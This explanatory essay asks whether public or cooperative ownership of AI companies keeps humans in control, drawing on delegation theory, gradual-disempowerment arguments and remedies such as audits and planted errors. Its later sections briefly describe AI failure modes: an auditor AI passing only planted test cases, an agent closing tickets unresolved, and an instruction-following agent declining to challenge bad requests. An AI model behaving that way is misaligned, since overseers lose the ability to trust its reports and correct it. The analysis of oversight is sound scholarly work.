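# Whether Collective Ownership of AI Keeps Humans in Control

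## What collective ownership of AI means and why delegation is the objection to it

Collective ownership of AI means that AI companies, models or computing capacity belong to a state, a public fund, a public body or the members of a cooperative or mutual, rather than to private investors. The idea entered mainstream American politics in June 2026, when US senator Bernie Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, proposed moving half the stock of the largest AI companies into a public fund. Euronews (2026) reported that President Donald Trump was also talking about a public stake. Advocates want both democratic control over the companies and a share of the money, two aims that Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) separates.

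Sharing the money from AI is easier than sharing control of it. Owners receive dividends whether or not they understand the business, but the owner of anything large exercises control through other people, and increasingly through AI systems.

In a hypothetical country that owns an AI company outright, the company's system processes disability benefit claims. May the system refuse a claim that no human has read?

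Voters elected a legislature that promised faster payments. The legislature passed an act that allows automated decisions "where appropriate". The minister responsible for the act set a target of ten days per claim. The government's ownership unit, which exercises the state's rights as shareholder, passed the target and a cost ceiling to the company's board. The board approved a policy that allows clear-cut refusals to go out without review. Managers defined "clear-cut" as a confidence score above 95%, and the system checks thousands of claims a week against that threshold.

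Nobody in this example disobeyed anyone, but the managers chose the 95% threshold, which a claimant would most want to know about, and the system produced the scores. If the minister asks whether the threshold is too loose, those same managers answer, using an error rate calculated from successful appeals, which leaves out claimants who gave up. The minister has formal authority, the legal right to decide, but real authority, effective control over the decision, may lie several steps further down.

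Economists and political scientists call the party who hands over a task the principal and the party who carries it out the agent. Calling an AI system an agent in this sense leaves open whether it has aims of its own. A delegation chain is a series of these pairs linking citizens or members to whoever makes the decision. Everyone in the middle is an agent of the party before them and a principal to the party after them. *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies* (Kaare Strøm, 2000) describes parliamentary government as such a chain. A later book of the same title, edited by Strøm, Wolfgang Müller and Torbjörn Bergman, traces four stages across 17 West European democracies: from voters to parliament, from parliament to the prime minister and cabinet, within the cabinet, and from ministers to civil servants.

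In assessing parliamentary government, Strøm distinguishes two ways delegation can go wrong. A principal may pick a bad agent (adverse selection), or a well-chosen agent may shirk or drift once in the job (moral hazard). He thinks parliamentary systems may be particularly well suited to dealing with adverse selection but are less certain to solve moral hazard. The benefits case is mostly a moral hazard problem, because the trouble begins after the choice of agent, which everyone may have made well.

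State ownership lengthens the chain of delegation at the company end. The leading international standard is the *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2015, revised May 2024) from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich market economies. In the revised text the OECD describes "a complex chain of agents" running through management, board, ownership entities, ministries, government and legislature, with principals who are remote or hard to identify. It warns both of politicians who meddle and of owners so passive that insiders serve themselves. The OECD takes no position in the guidelines on whether a given activity should be publicly owned, so its diagnosis is more useful here than a critic's would be.

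### What an owner actually gets

Forms of collective ownership differ in who is at the top of the chain and what that party can do. Details vary by country and founding document, but the usual pattern is as follows.

| Form | Who owns | What the owner can usually do |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state ownership | The state, through a ministry or ownership unit | Appoint and remove the board, take the profit |
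| Part state ownership | The state, beside private investors | Vote in proportion to its shares, name some directors |
| Public fund | A fund that invests on the public's behalf | Collect dividends, vote what are often small stakes |
| Public body | No shareholders; a statute sets the task | Legislature sets mandate and budget, ministers appoint the head |
| Cooperative | Members, such as workers or customers | Elect the board, one vote each whatever their capital |
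| Mutual | Customers, such as policyholders or depositors | Elect the board, benefit through reserves or better terms |

Where there are shares, each share carries rights to income, votes, some information, and sometimes a seat on the board. An owner can easily have some of these rights without the others. Tax Research UK (2026) observes that small minority stakes in employee share schemes may pay dividends while giving workers almost no influence over company decisions. People tend to forget the right to information. An ordinary shareholder sees the accounts and whatever is presented at the general meeting. A director sees much more, but still mostly reads what managers put in the board papers.

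A shareholder's control over a company increases when its stake crosses certain voting thresholds. People's Policy Project (2026), an American think tank that favours public ownership, lists Norwegian state holdings of 53.97% in the telecoms company Telenor, 67% in the energy company Equinor and 34% in the bank DNB. Norwegian company law requires two-thirds of the votes to change a company's articles, its basic rules. A 34% stake can therefore block such a change, just over half wins ordinary votes, and 67% can change the articles alone. The 50% stake Sanders chose could block the other shareholders in an ordinary vote but not outvote them. This fits his statement that the government could "block decisions that hurt our citizens" and "push for" others.

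People's Policy Project also says that "sovereign wealth fund" is the wrong label for large strategic holdings in a few firms. A sovereign wealth fund normally spreads its money over many companies to earn returns. Large strategic holdings instead make the firms state-owned enterprises, which are companies a government holds enough shares in to control, or in this case partial state-owned enterprises. The distinction matters for control because a fund with small stakes in thousands of companies has little reason to study any one of them.

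A public body that builds its own AI model avoids the shareholder's position. *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, published on Schneier on Security, argues that the democratic gain comes from government itself making the design decisions about training and deployment. This requires officials who can make those decisions well, and the article concedes that AI cannot supply them. In *Socialist Co-Ops Against Silicon Valley Empires*, Stefano Tortorici and Scholz (2026) doubt that government has such officials, because underfunded agencies have relied on private contractors for so long that they can no longer do what reformers ask. Tortorici and Scholz look to cooperatives instead. They worry about dependency, in which a principal can no longer take a task back because it has lost the skill or the means.

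### Owners who do not control

The classic account of this problem concerns private firms. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means argued that large American companies had separated ownership from control. When thousands of people each hold a small share of the stock, none of them has the votes to remove the directors or much reason to study the business, so managers who own very little of the company end up running it.

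State ownership shifts the dispersal that worried Berle and Means from shareholders to citizens. A government with half the shares is a highly concentrated owner with every reason to pay attention, but it holds those shares for citizens, who are more scattered than any body of shareholders. Citizens cannot sell their stake, they vote on many other matters at the same time, and few will ever read an annual report. The OECD adds that managers of state-owned firms may also escape the threats of takeover and bankruptcy that discipline managers of private firms.

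AI could widen the gap between owning a firm and controlling it. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Beren Millidge argues that investors already have little power beyond stopping the worst abuses, because managers know the firm from inside and care about it more. If AI systems that work faster, know more and coordinate better with one another replace those managers, he expects human owners to lose most of their influence, perhaps long before they lose legal ownership.

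Millidge thinks they may lose that as well. If a little of each round's new wealth goes to newcomers, the old owners' share shrinks geometrically. On the simplest reading, losing 1% each round leaves them with 0.99ⁿ of the total after *n* rounds, which is half after about 69. If they keep only half of the new value each time, which he considers closer to the historical record, they have about 3% after five. The formula is crude because it treats every round as replacing the whole capital stock, but a one-off public stake in today's AI companies would similarly lose share to companies founded later.

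Millidge's evidence is an analogy with landed aristocrats in the Industrial Revolution. The analogy is weaker for a state than for an investor, because a state can tax again and pass laws, which a shareholder cannot do. His partial answer is that the aristocrats also controlled the political system and still lost their position.

### Why institutions might stop needing people

Most of the above would also apply to a state railway. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes an argument specific to AI, about the top of the chain.

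Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well today for two reasons. People steer these systems openly, through actions such as voting, buying and striking. The systems also depend on people. A state needs workers to tax, soldiers who will follow orders and clerks who will apply the rules, and any of them can refuse. Following the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues attribute much of the growth of responsive government to this dependence, because states that wanted skilled workers and motivated armies had reason to build schools and extend political rights. They suspect that this dependence matters more than voting, and that nobody notices it "because we have never seen its absence".

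AI that can do the work of taxpayers, soldiers and clerks removes the state's need for them. Elections continue, but citizens have less leverage to back up their votes. This requires no rebellion by machines or plot by politicians, because each ministry and firm adopts the better tool for its own local reasons. The essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* similarly argues that AI which replaces labour reduces a society's incentive to care about people.

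Kulveit and colleagues consider the obvious remedy, redistribution by the state, and find that it gives the state leverage over its citizens. Citizens would depend on the government for payments, while the government, funded by AI revenue, would no longer depend on their earnings. The paper discusses redistribution in general, but the argument also applies to public ownership, because a government funded by AI dividends would be in the same position. Paying citizens an income from AI could therefore weaken the control that collective ownership is meant to give them.

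Their nearest evidence is the "rentier state", a country that lives on oil or similar income and so depends less on its taxpayers' goodwill. Norway is a counterexample. It has an oil fund now worth more than $2 trillion, which Sanders points to, and it is a solid democracy. But Norwegians still work and pay taxes, and AI might change that. Norway shows that resource wealth need not corrupt a state that already answers to its people, but not what happens when the state stops needing them. No historical case shows that, so this part of the argument rests on a plausible mechanism that hasn't been tested.

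Critics question whether institutions were ever "fairly aligned" with people; if they weren't, the argument that AI would cause a decline from that state starts from a false premise. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), examined 1,779 US policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and concluded that average citizens had little independent influence on the outcomes, though others in the field dispute this. In a comment on GideonF's *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (2025), David Manheim noted that a majority in a liberal democracy could not reliably get a particular data centre switched off, for reasons that have little to do with AI. David Krueger, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, replied that technologies for turning money into influence, such as algorithmic trading and marketing,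 were arguably doing this already. He leans towards seeing a continuing trend, and says that his co-author David Duvenaud would stress a break at the point where humans become redundant.

Kulveit and colleagues can answer this objection. They say in a footnote that they do not claim the systems satisfy people completely, and a state that is only slightly responsive to its citizens can still become less so. The objection is more serious for collective ownership, because the proposals would give AI to the institutions whose responsiveness is in doubt. *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (2026), from the American socialist magazine Jacobin, which wants private ownership to end, acknowledges that a large federal stake would have this problem under present conditions.

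### A lever, or a new name for the principal

Supporters of public ownership can grant nearly all of this. Managers also know more than owners in private companies, where the owners want returns. A badly informed public owner may still be better than none. If people lose their bargaining power as workers, a legal claim on the companies is one of the few kinds of leverage they have left. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that publicly owned models could follow democratic values instead of corporate profits.

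People's Policy Project argues on practical grounds that ownership gives "more fine-tuned control" than regulation, and gives it faster. Its examples are a halt to the outsourcing of some IT jobs at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, and the use of a "golden share", which carries special veto rights, to keep a U.S. Steel plant in Illinois open. Both are real interventions, but they concern things anyone can see from outside, such as whether a plant is open. A confidence threshold inside a benefits system is much harder to see, and these cases provide little evidence about whether an owner would notice it.

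Sceptics, some of them on the left, reply that a public stake changes who the principal is in name but does not reduce the agent's advantage. Jacobin's *Don’t Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) cites the economist Cecilia Rikap's point that ownership does not equal control, and calls for the people whom AI affects to make the decisions themselves. GideonF gives a stronger version of the objection, in which AI systems always shut down when told to but the owner's veto still becomes nominal, because switching them off would cause too much loss or because organisations that use the veto lose to those that do not. In the benefits case, the minister can order the system off tomorrow, but if the agency dismissed its caseworkers two years ago, the payments will stop too.

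The supporters' case would be stronger if public owners sometimes overruled better-informed managers on technical matters and their decisions held. It would also be stronger if public bodies used AI differently from private firms doing the same job, for example with more human review or looser terms for appeal, or if some took back tasks they had handed over. Sceptics expect boards to approve nearly everything managers propose, owners to learn of failures from courts and journalists, and public and private operators to settle on much the same thresholds and staffing.

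An owner who never intervenes is weak evidence for or against the owner being in control, because the owner may be satisfied or may be unaware of what the managers are doing. Cases where the owner and managers wanted different things are more informative, provided someone recorded who prevailed.

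## What delegation theory predicts when the adviser knows more than the owner

An owner who almost never overrules an adviser may be negligent or sensible. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) shows when deferring is sensible. The paper is about firms, and the agent in its model is a person, but the same reasoning covers a minister and a benefits system.

In their model, a principal chooses one of several projects, or none. The projects look identical until someone studies them, and at least one is so bad that choosing at random is worse than doing nothing. A principal who studies them learns what each is worth with probability *E*. This takes effort *g*(*E*), which rises faster as she gets closer to certainty. The agent learns the same with probability *e*.

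If the principal is informed, she picks her favourite, which is worth *B* to her. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth α*B* to her on average. If neither is, nothing happens. The number α measures congruence, which in the simplest version of the model is the chance that both of them prefer the same project. The principal's expected payoff is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*(*E*)

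and she studies up to the point where a little more effort costs what it brings in:

*g*′(*E*) = (1 − α*e*)*B*

As the agent becomes better informed, or his preferences move closer to the principal's, the right-hand side shrinks and she studies less. He effectively decides whenever he knows the answer and she does not, which happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. She could still refuse his proposal, but she accepts it because she gains something from it and would get nothing by refusing.

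That last step depends on the agent's preferred project never being worse for the principal than no project. Aghion and Tirole note that if some proposals would harm her, she can withhold approval until the agent proves that his would not. A wrongly refused disability claim is plausibly worse than a late decision, so the minister has more reason to withhold approval than the principal in the basic model.

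### A worked example

Let *B* = 1 and *g*(*E*) = *E*²/2, and treat *e* as given. Then *E* = 1 − α*e*. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates for any real institution.

| Adviser | Owner is informed | Adviser settles it | Nobody knows, nothing happens | Owner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 0.5, congruence 0.9 | 55% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 0.60 |
| *e* = 0.99, congruence 0.9 | 10.9% | 88% | 1% | 0.90 |
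| *e* = 0.99, congruence 0.5, owner knows this | 50.5% | 49% | 0.5% | 0.62 |
| *e* = 0.99, congruence 0.5, owner believes 0.9 | 10.9% | 88% | 1% | 0.54 |

Replacing a middling adviser with an excellent one raises the adviser's share of decisions from 22.5% to 88%, even though the law stays the same. The owner's payoff rises by half, so she is right to let the adviser decide more, and a rule that made her keep studying as hard as before would leave her worse off.

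About half of her gain is effort she no longer spends. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) makes a similar point about policing, arguing that general-purpose AI automates the analysis a human reviewer was supposed to contribute, so a police force gets the promised automation only to the extent that it relaxes oversight. An agency that keeps its promise of full human review will therefore not get the full savings, because reviewers will still spend some of the hours it budgeted to save.

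With any positive congruence, and any cost that rises ever more steeply, a better-informed agent means a less-informed principal. The size of the shift depends on the cost formula. Aghion and Tirole assume that complete certainty is prohibitively expensive, but the simple formula above does not. Under a formula that does (a marginal cost of *E*/(1 − *E*)), the agent's share moves from 32% to 89% instead. Predicting what would happen in a real ministry would require measuring how much it costs that ministry to find things out.

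Holding *e* fixed is also a simplification, though a better one for AI than for people. In the original model, an agent who expects his boss to overrule him puts in less effort, and protecting his initiative is one of the main reasons to delegate. Overruling a trained AI system does not make its later advice less informed. This argument for a hands-off owner therefore mostly doesn't apply to the AI itself, but it still applies to the managers who run it.

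### When the owner misjudges the adviser

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) grants that an artificial agent has no interests of its own, which removes the usual conflict with an employee who prefers leisure or a bigger department. Congruence can still be imperfect for two reasons. Nobody can write an objective down completely, so an agent told to resolve support tickets quickly may close them unresolved. The agent also acts on information that the principal never sees and might have rejected. Either problem is enough to push α below 1.

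The last two rows of the table describe the same adviser. An owner who knows that its congruence is only 0.5 studies about half the cases herself and ends up slightly better off than with the old adviser. An owner who wrongly believes it is 0.9 ends up worse off than with the old adviser, so in this example her mistake does more harm than the adviser's defects. At the effort she chooses under that belief, the new adviser is better than the old one only if its true congruence is above about 0.56, and below 0.45 she would do better with no adviser.

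In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) object that Aghion and Tirole's model assumes the principal knows the agent's bias, which is unrealistic for AI. In their own framework, the principal is unsure of both the system's aims and its competence. They prove that being willing to hand over any decision, whatever it is, requires near-perfect alignment. But handing over a limited class of decisions can be rational even with considerable misalignment, if the system knows enough more than the principal does. They add that a capable system has options people lack and will meet problems people would not have met, so a good record on old work is a poor guide to how it will perform on new work.

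An owner can fairly easily find out that she has misjudged her adviser if the decisions are repeated. An owner who is informed on 109 cases out of 1,000 would disagree with the adviser on about 11 of them if congruence were 0.9 and about 54 if it were 0.5. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) builds a policy on this kind of learning, in which an organisation keeps adjusting the AI's authority as it gathers evidence about the AI. This requires recurring decisions and an owner who can recognise a right answer. A benefits agency has thousands of claims to compare, but it sets its confidence threshold only once, so it cannot check advice about the threshold in the same way.

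She might also keep checking at the old rate as insurance. In the example, this gives her 0.80 if the adviser deserves its reputation and 0.62 if it does not, while relaxing gives her 0.90 and 0.54. She gives up 0.10 in the good case to gain 0.08 in the bad one, so of these two levels of effort she would choose the higher only if she thought the bad case more likely than not. So an owner can be quite worried about an AI system and still have no good reason, given her own beliefs and goals, to watch it as closely as she watched its predecessor.

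### Many owners and many links

Aghion and Tirole also consider several equal co-owners, each of whom receives a fraction of the return but bears the whole burden of her own research. If any one of them learns the answer, all benefit, so each is tempted to leave the work to the others. In the first row of the table, a single owner is informed 55% of the time. With two co-owners, at least one is informed 38% of the time, and with a very large number, about 31%. Even 31% is too high for citizens, because the formula assumes that the first bit of research is no burden, whereas learning anything at all about a benefits algorithm takes an evening. Aghion and Tirole point out that the result can reverse if research becomes much more burdensome for each person beyond a certain point, because many part-time monitors may then find out more than a single owner would.

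When co-owners want different things, as several ministries might, a subordinate who answers to all of them may play them off against one another, though their rivalry can also give each one a reason to check for itself. If the owner in the first row were overloaded with ten such advisers to supervise, she would be informed on 5.5% of each one's decisions. Urgency also makes her more likely to sign.

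Aghion and Tirole left longer hierarchies to later work, but simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how they behave. The chain in the benefits case has six links, from the voters down to the AI system. If each link passes on what the party above wanted 90% of the time, the system does what voters wanted 0.9⁶, or 53%, of the time. At 95% per link, the figure rises to 74%. For the system to do what voters wanted 90% of the time, each link would need to be more than 98% reliable.

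The calculation assumes that distortions at different links are independent and that no one further down repairs them. Without independence, 0.9 per link could give an overall fidelity anywhere from 40%, if the failures never coincide, to 90%, if they always do. Failures would be expected to coincide if every office in the chain consulted the same AI system. Average fidelity could then go up, but an error at the top would look right to everyone below. Fidelity also rises above 53% when someone repairs a distortion, for instance when a board notices that the minister's target conflicts with the act. But it is lower on the questions for which control matters, because those are the ones where the parties disagree and where intent is mainly lost.

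Some recent papers try to treat such chains formally. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) defines the loss at a delegate as the difference between what it pursues and the welfare of the person it ultimately serves, and cautions that this difference is meaningful only if both are measured on the same scale. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) contains a rule that an agent may never pass on more authority than it received. The rule would stop a benefits system from giving a subcontracted AI access to bank records that the system itself cannot access, but it does not ensure that each agent passes on the voters' intent. Mistakes may also be corrected less often when the delegates are machines. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that an AI agent trained to follow instructions and to please may be reluctant to challenge a bad request from a person or another agent.

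A private AI company has a shorter chain, with three links from shareholders to system, which on the same assumption would preserve 73% of what shareholders want. But citizens who want something from the company have to go through a legislature, a regulator and then the company's own hierarchy, which isn't obviously shorter than the route through collective ownership.

Delegation at a single link can change abruptly. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who may do a task herself, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. For a given amount of checking, her payoff is linear in the share she hands over, so she hands over everything or nothing, and a tiny difference in her ability to spot errors can switch her between the two.

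In Huang and colleagues' model, with the default numbers, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and a worker of middling speed who is bad at spotting errors succeeds 75% of the time. She still gains 1.1 units by handing all her work to the AI unchecked, because she saves effort, while her institution loses 1.85 units. Nobody in the model is biased or gullible, so training people to distrust machines would not fix the problem. Huang and colleagues also find that improving the AI can lower the institution's payoff, because some workers stop checking when the system is better.

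### Competence against control

In work published in 2020, the political scientists Kenneth Abbott, Philipp Genschel, Duncan Snidal and Bernhard Zangl describe a similar problem, which they call the competence–control dilemma. A government that works through others wants them to be competent, but their competence gives them leverage over the government. If it restricts them to prevent this, it stops them from using or developing the skills it needed. *The competence–control dilemma and the institutional design of European Union agencies* (2024) treats this dilemma as inherent in governing through intermediaries and applies it to the agencies that EU member states rely on to regulate their common market.

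Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, extend the dilemma to AI. An agent far more expert than its principal can gain power over it, and they see this happening in three ways. Officials cannot follow how the system reaches its decisions (poor assessability). The agency loses the staff who could do the work without it (dependency). People affected by a decision have no clear way to challenge it (poor contestability). They call this pattern "failure by success", because good early results lead a government to delegate more.

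Dependency corresponds to a variant of Aghion and Tirole's model in which the agent acts without prior approval and the principal can stop him afterwards, but doing so harms her. She stops him only when his choice would harm her more. Every round of redundancies among caseworkers makes stopping the AI more harmful, so larger errors are no longer worth stopping.

Supporters of public ownership can also read the model more hopefully, because AI might make the owner better informed too. In the example, if the cost of studying a case fell to about a fifth of what it was, the owner facing the excellent adviser would go back to being informed 55% of the time. A fall that large seems believable for work like reading board papers. But if the owner studies with the same AI system that advises her, or a closely related one, *E* no longer measures independent knowledge, and the 55% means little.

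### Remedies when the auditor is also an AI

The literature on delegation describes four main ways a badly informed principal can recover some control. All of them date from a time when the adviser, the rival and the auditor were different people.

An adviser who wants to win will present information selectively. Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole argued in 1999 that competition between opposed advocates can curb this. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies their argument, along with Aghion and Tirole's, to AI advice, and observes that a system that draws up the list of options can gain real authority even though managers keep final approval. A rival adviser helps most when it can add options to the list.

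A rival adviser is more useful the more its mistakes differ from the first adviser's. If two reviewers each miss 10% of flaws independently, both will miss the same flaw only 1% of the time. If they are the same model under two names, they both miss the same 10%, and their agreement reassures the owner anyway. Giving two copies opposite briefs probably recovers part of the benefit, since each is then directed to look for the other's weak points, but neither can point out flaws that both miss. To get an independent second opinion, a public owner would need either human reviewers or a system from a different maker with different training data.

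Random audits normally work because the agent cannot tell which cases the principal will check. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, show why they fail when the agent's job is to check an AI's output. If the AI is wrong with probability *p*, the checker's effort makes a difference only in that fraction of cases, so a reward for accuracy has to grow roughly as 1/*p* to sustain that effort. In their simplest model, getting half of full effort takes a reward of 50 per correct answer when the AI errs once in 100 cases, and 500 when it errs once in 1,000. Random audits have the same problem. More elaborate reward schemes that depend only on accuracy can slow the growth of the payment but cannot stop it.

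The proposed remedy is to plant errors. The principal makes the AI give a wrong answer in, say, 5% of cases and pays the checker a bonus for each one corrected. The checker's incentive then depends on the planted error rate, which the principal controls, rather than on the AI's accuracy. In that simplest version, getting the same half effort requires a bonus of 10, which costs the principal an average of 0.25 per case however accurate the AI becomes.

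An AI auditor doesn't need a bonus to motivate it, but it may share blind spots with the system it audits. Planted errors can help here too, because they measure how much the auditor catches. These errors have to resemble the system's real mistakes, and someone has to know the right answers. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing past errors that people caught and corrected, but an agency whose people have stopped catching errors will run out of these. An auditor that can recognise planted cases may also perform well only on those.

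Adding more AI auditors does not solve this problem. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that if an accountable person hands the checking to an AI, somebody must check the AI's work, and this chain ends with a human reviewer whose time is limited. In the paper's example, a review agency becomes twice as accurate, but AI lets developers submit three times as many applications, so the agency approves 50% more harmful ones.

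A person who expects the machine to decide may also stop gathering information. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a 2020 model in which human staff "fall asleep at the wheel" once an AI has formal authority and uses it often. In that model, an organisation can do better by leaving decisions with people, even when the AI predicts better, or by making the AI less reliable than it could be. This gives a public owner a reason to keep formal authority with officials even if the AI is right more often.

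In a 1984 article on the US Congress, Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared two kinds of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators inspect a sample of what agencies do. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up rules that let citizens and interest groups notice a problem, object to it and seek a remedy. McCubbins and Schwartz thought Congress sensibly prefers fire alarms, which take less of legislators' time and effort and direct them to problems their voters care about.

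Of the remedies that rely on someone else's information, complaints from claimants should hold up best when the other parties are similar AI systems. A claimant knows things about her own illness that no model in the chain has seen, so her errors won't simply repeat theirs. But a person still has to see the complaint. If the agency sorts appeals with the model that refused the claims, the model is likely to dismiss an appeal for the same reason it refused the claim. AI could make complaining easier by helping people write appeals, but the extra volume would strengthen the case for automatic sorting. Complaints will also miss some errors, because people who receive too much rarely report it, and claimants who don't know a threshold exists can't object to where managers set it.

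Aghion and Tirole mention that a principal can raise congruence by restricting what a subordinate may do, and that when both parties know in advance that an option is harmful, the best contract rules it out. This remedy doesn't depend on anyone's judgement at the time of the decision, so similarity between systems does not weaken it much, provided that something other than the system enforces the limit. It also fits Herrmann and colleagues' finding, since a narrow task tolerates more misalignment than a broad one. However, the owner has to know beforehand which options are bad, and she loses whatever the system would have done well with the options she removes.

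In the benefits case, the legislature could let the system approve claims but forbid it to refuse any. This would end wrongful refusals by the system but not wrongful approvals. Someone would have to read every case the system did not approve, which would bring back much of the cost that automation was meant to save. If managers respond by allowing two minutes per file, the readers will mostly sign what the system suggests.

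## Tests for whether an owner controls a delegated institution

No electorate could decide thousands of benefit claims a week, or most other public business in a large country. So the political scientist Robert Dahl's *On Democracy* (2015) puts elected officials with constitutional control over policy first among the institutions of modern representative democracy. But if citizens control most decisions only through other people, anyone who claims that citizens are in control has to say what they keep for themselves. The main answers are normative arguments, which can establish what to look for in a state-owned company or a cooperative. Only evidence about those institutions can show whether they have it.

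### What citizens keep when they delegate

Dahl used five criteria to judge how democratic a process is, and *Deliberative Mini-Publics* applies them to forums of ordinary citizens. Two of them are directly relevant to delegation. Control of the agenda means the people can decide which matters are political and which come up for decision. Enlightened understanding means they have ample and equal opportunities to find out which choice would serve their interests.

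Dahl (1989) allows the people in *Democracy and Its Critics* to delegate as much authority as they like, provided they can take it back. He calls an irrevocable grant "alienation" and warns that delegation can turn into it. In the benefits case, the legislature delegated authority when it passed the act. The delegation moved towards alienation when the agency dismissed its caseworkers, although nobody voted for that.

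In the same book, Dahl argues against guardianship, the idea that a better-informed minority should rule, partly because policy involves trade-offs that expertise does not settle. A model may predict more accurately than officials how many claims a threshold will wrongly refuse, but that doesn't mean it is better at deciding how many wrongful refusals a faster service is worth.

In *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* (2004), the philosopher Philip Pettit starts from the familiar view that democracy lets a people assert its collective will, and adds a second dimension, the power to contest what government does. In *Republicanism* (1997), he said that contesting a decision requires a basis for the challenge, a channel for making it and a forum that will hear it. A claimant who receives only a score from an agency has no basis for a challenge, even if the agency has an appeals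 office.

Colorado State University's *Democracy what why how* (2025), a lecture handout, sets out a "tough-luck test". People who lose out under a decision should be able to put it down to bad luck rather than a hostile or indifferent will. They can do so if the system forces government to weigh their claims along with everyone else's. The test allows officials some discretion, as long as they can expect resistance when they abuse it.

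One objection is that the judges and officials who hear challenges are often unelected themselves, and another is that every new forum gives someone else the power to block decisions. In *Dispersing Power within the State*, Pettit argues against critics that dispersing power neither undermines popular control nor causes gridlock. Even if he is right in general, an agency could still spend so much on hearings that it decides claims late.

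In *Unelected Power*, Paul Tucker (2018), a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, examines bodies that legislators deliberately put beyond the reach of day-to-day politics. He separates the question of whether to create such a body from how to do it. He argues that legislators should create one only if the public broadly agrees on its purpose, politicians could not credibly commit to that purpose themselves, and the work involves no big choices about distribution or basic values, such as those on tax and social security.

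If a task qualifies, the legislature should debate and set a clear objective that outsiders can monitor. The body's members should decide by vote after deliberation, publish the principles they will follow when using their discretion, and interfere with people's freedoms no more than the objective requires. They should also disclose enough information for the legislature to decide whether to maintain, amend or repeal the arrangement.

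In *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, an essay for The Regulatory Review, Tucker argues that expertise cannot justify this kind of independence, because experts could publish their advice and leave politicians to decide. By the same reasoning, a system's accuracy is a good reason to consult it but not enough reason to let it decide. His criteria would also rule out letting an independent body choose the 95% threshold in the benefits case, because choosing it means weighing wrongful refusals against public money.

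### When the last agent is a machine

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, deal with the bottom of the chain of delegation. They focus on weapons but intend their account to apply more widely. They reject the idea that having a person "in the loop" is enough for control, since someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on takes part in a process without controlling it. Their account sets two necessary conditions for control, tracking and tracing.

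Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts those reasons are about. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure of tracking with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. It gave the right answers, but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

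A benefits system could likewise have high congruence without tracking if it matched the minister's decision on every current case but kept refusing the same people after the legislature changed the rules. An owner can check for tracking by changing one fact in a set of old claims and running them again. Changing a relevant fact, such as a doctor's finding, should change the decisions, but changing only the claimant's postcode should not.

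Tracing means that at least one person who designs or runs the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. This produces a responsibility gap, which Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, defines as a situation where no moral agent is responsible. In the benefits agency, the engineers may know that a confidence score of 95% does not mean a 95% chance of being right, while the minister who answers to parliament thinks it does.

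The human reasons that a system tracks can be those of someone other than its operator, such as a legislator, so the account can be applied to long chains of delegation. The reasons can also be bad. On this account, a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war is in control of it, and a government could control a benefits system perfectly and use it to treat claimants harshly.

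Wuttke and colleagues arrive at assessability, dependency and contestability by comparing AI with the standard assumptions of principal-agent theory. Most of these assumptions hold for AI, including that the principal cannot watch the agent work. The assumption that the principal has the stronger bargaining position fits worst. Governments often depend on outside suppliers and standard products, and they find it harder to renegotiate once software has replaced their staff.

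Assessability matters because a principal who cannot see the work needs another way to check it. Dependency follows from the principal's weak bargaining position. Contestability matters because the principal needs to be able to sanction or override an agent who goes wrong. In a survey experiment, Wuttke and colleagues expressed dependency as the statement that the government "could no longer function effectively without relying on AI systems".

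Their idea of contestability covers both the principal's power to override the agent and an affected person's power to appeal. It is better to test these separately, because one can exist without the other. For example, a claimant may win her appeal against a system that the minister depends on too heavily to switch off.

### How far up the ladder public ownership reaches

Another approach ranks arrangements by how much power citizens have. Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of citizen participation" has eight rungs. On the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, officials try to educate or "cure" people. On the next three, informing, consultation and placation, people can hear and be heard but don't decide anything. They share or hold the power to decide only on the top three: partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

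*The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) adapts the ladder into four tiers. In the lowest tier, people only consume AI. In the second, companies take some feedback from users, and in the third, governments set the rules. In the top tier, citizens hold authority through bodies such as data trusts, cooperatives and assemblies. The paper ranks government control below citizen control because rules set from above may miss local knowledge and governments have other priorities.

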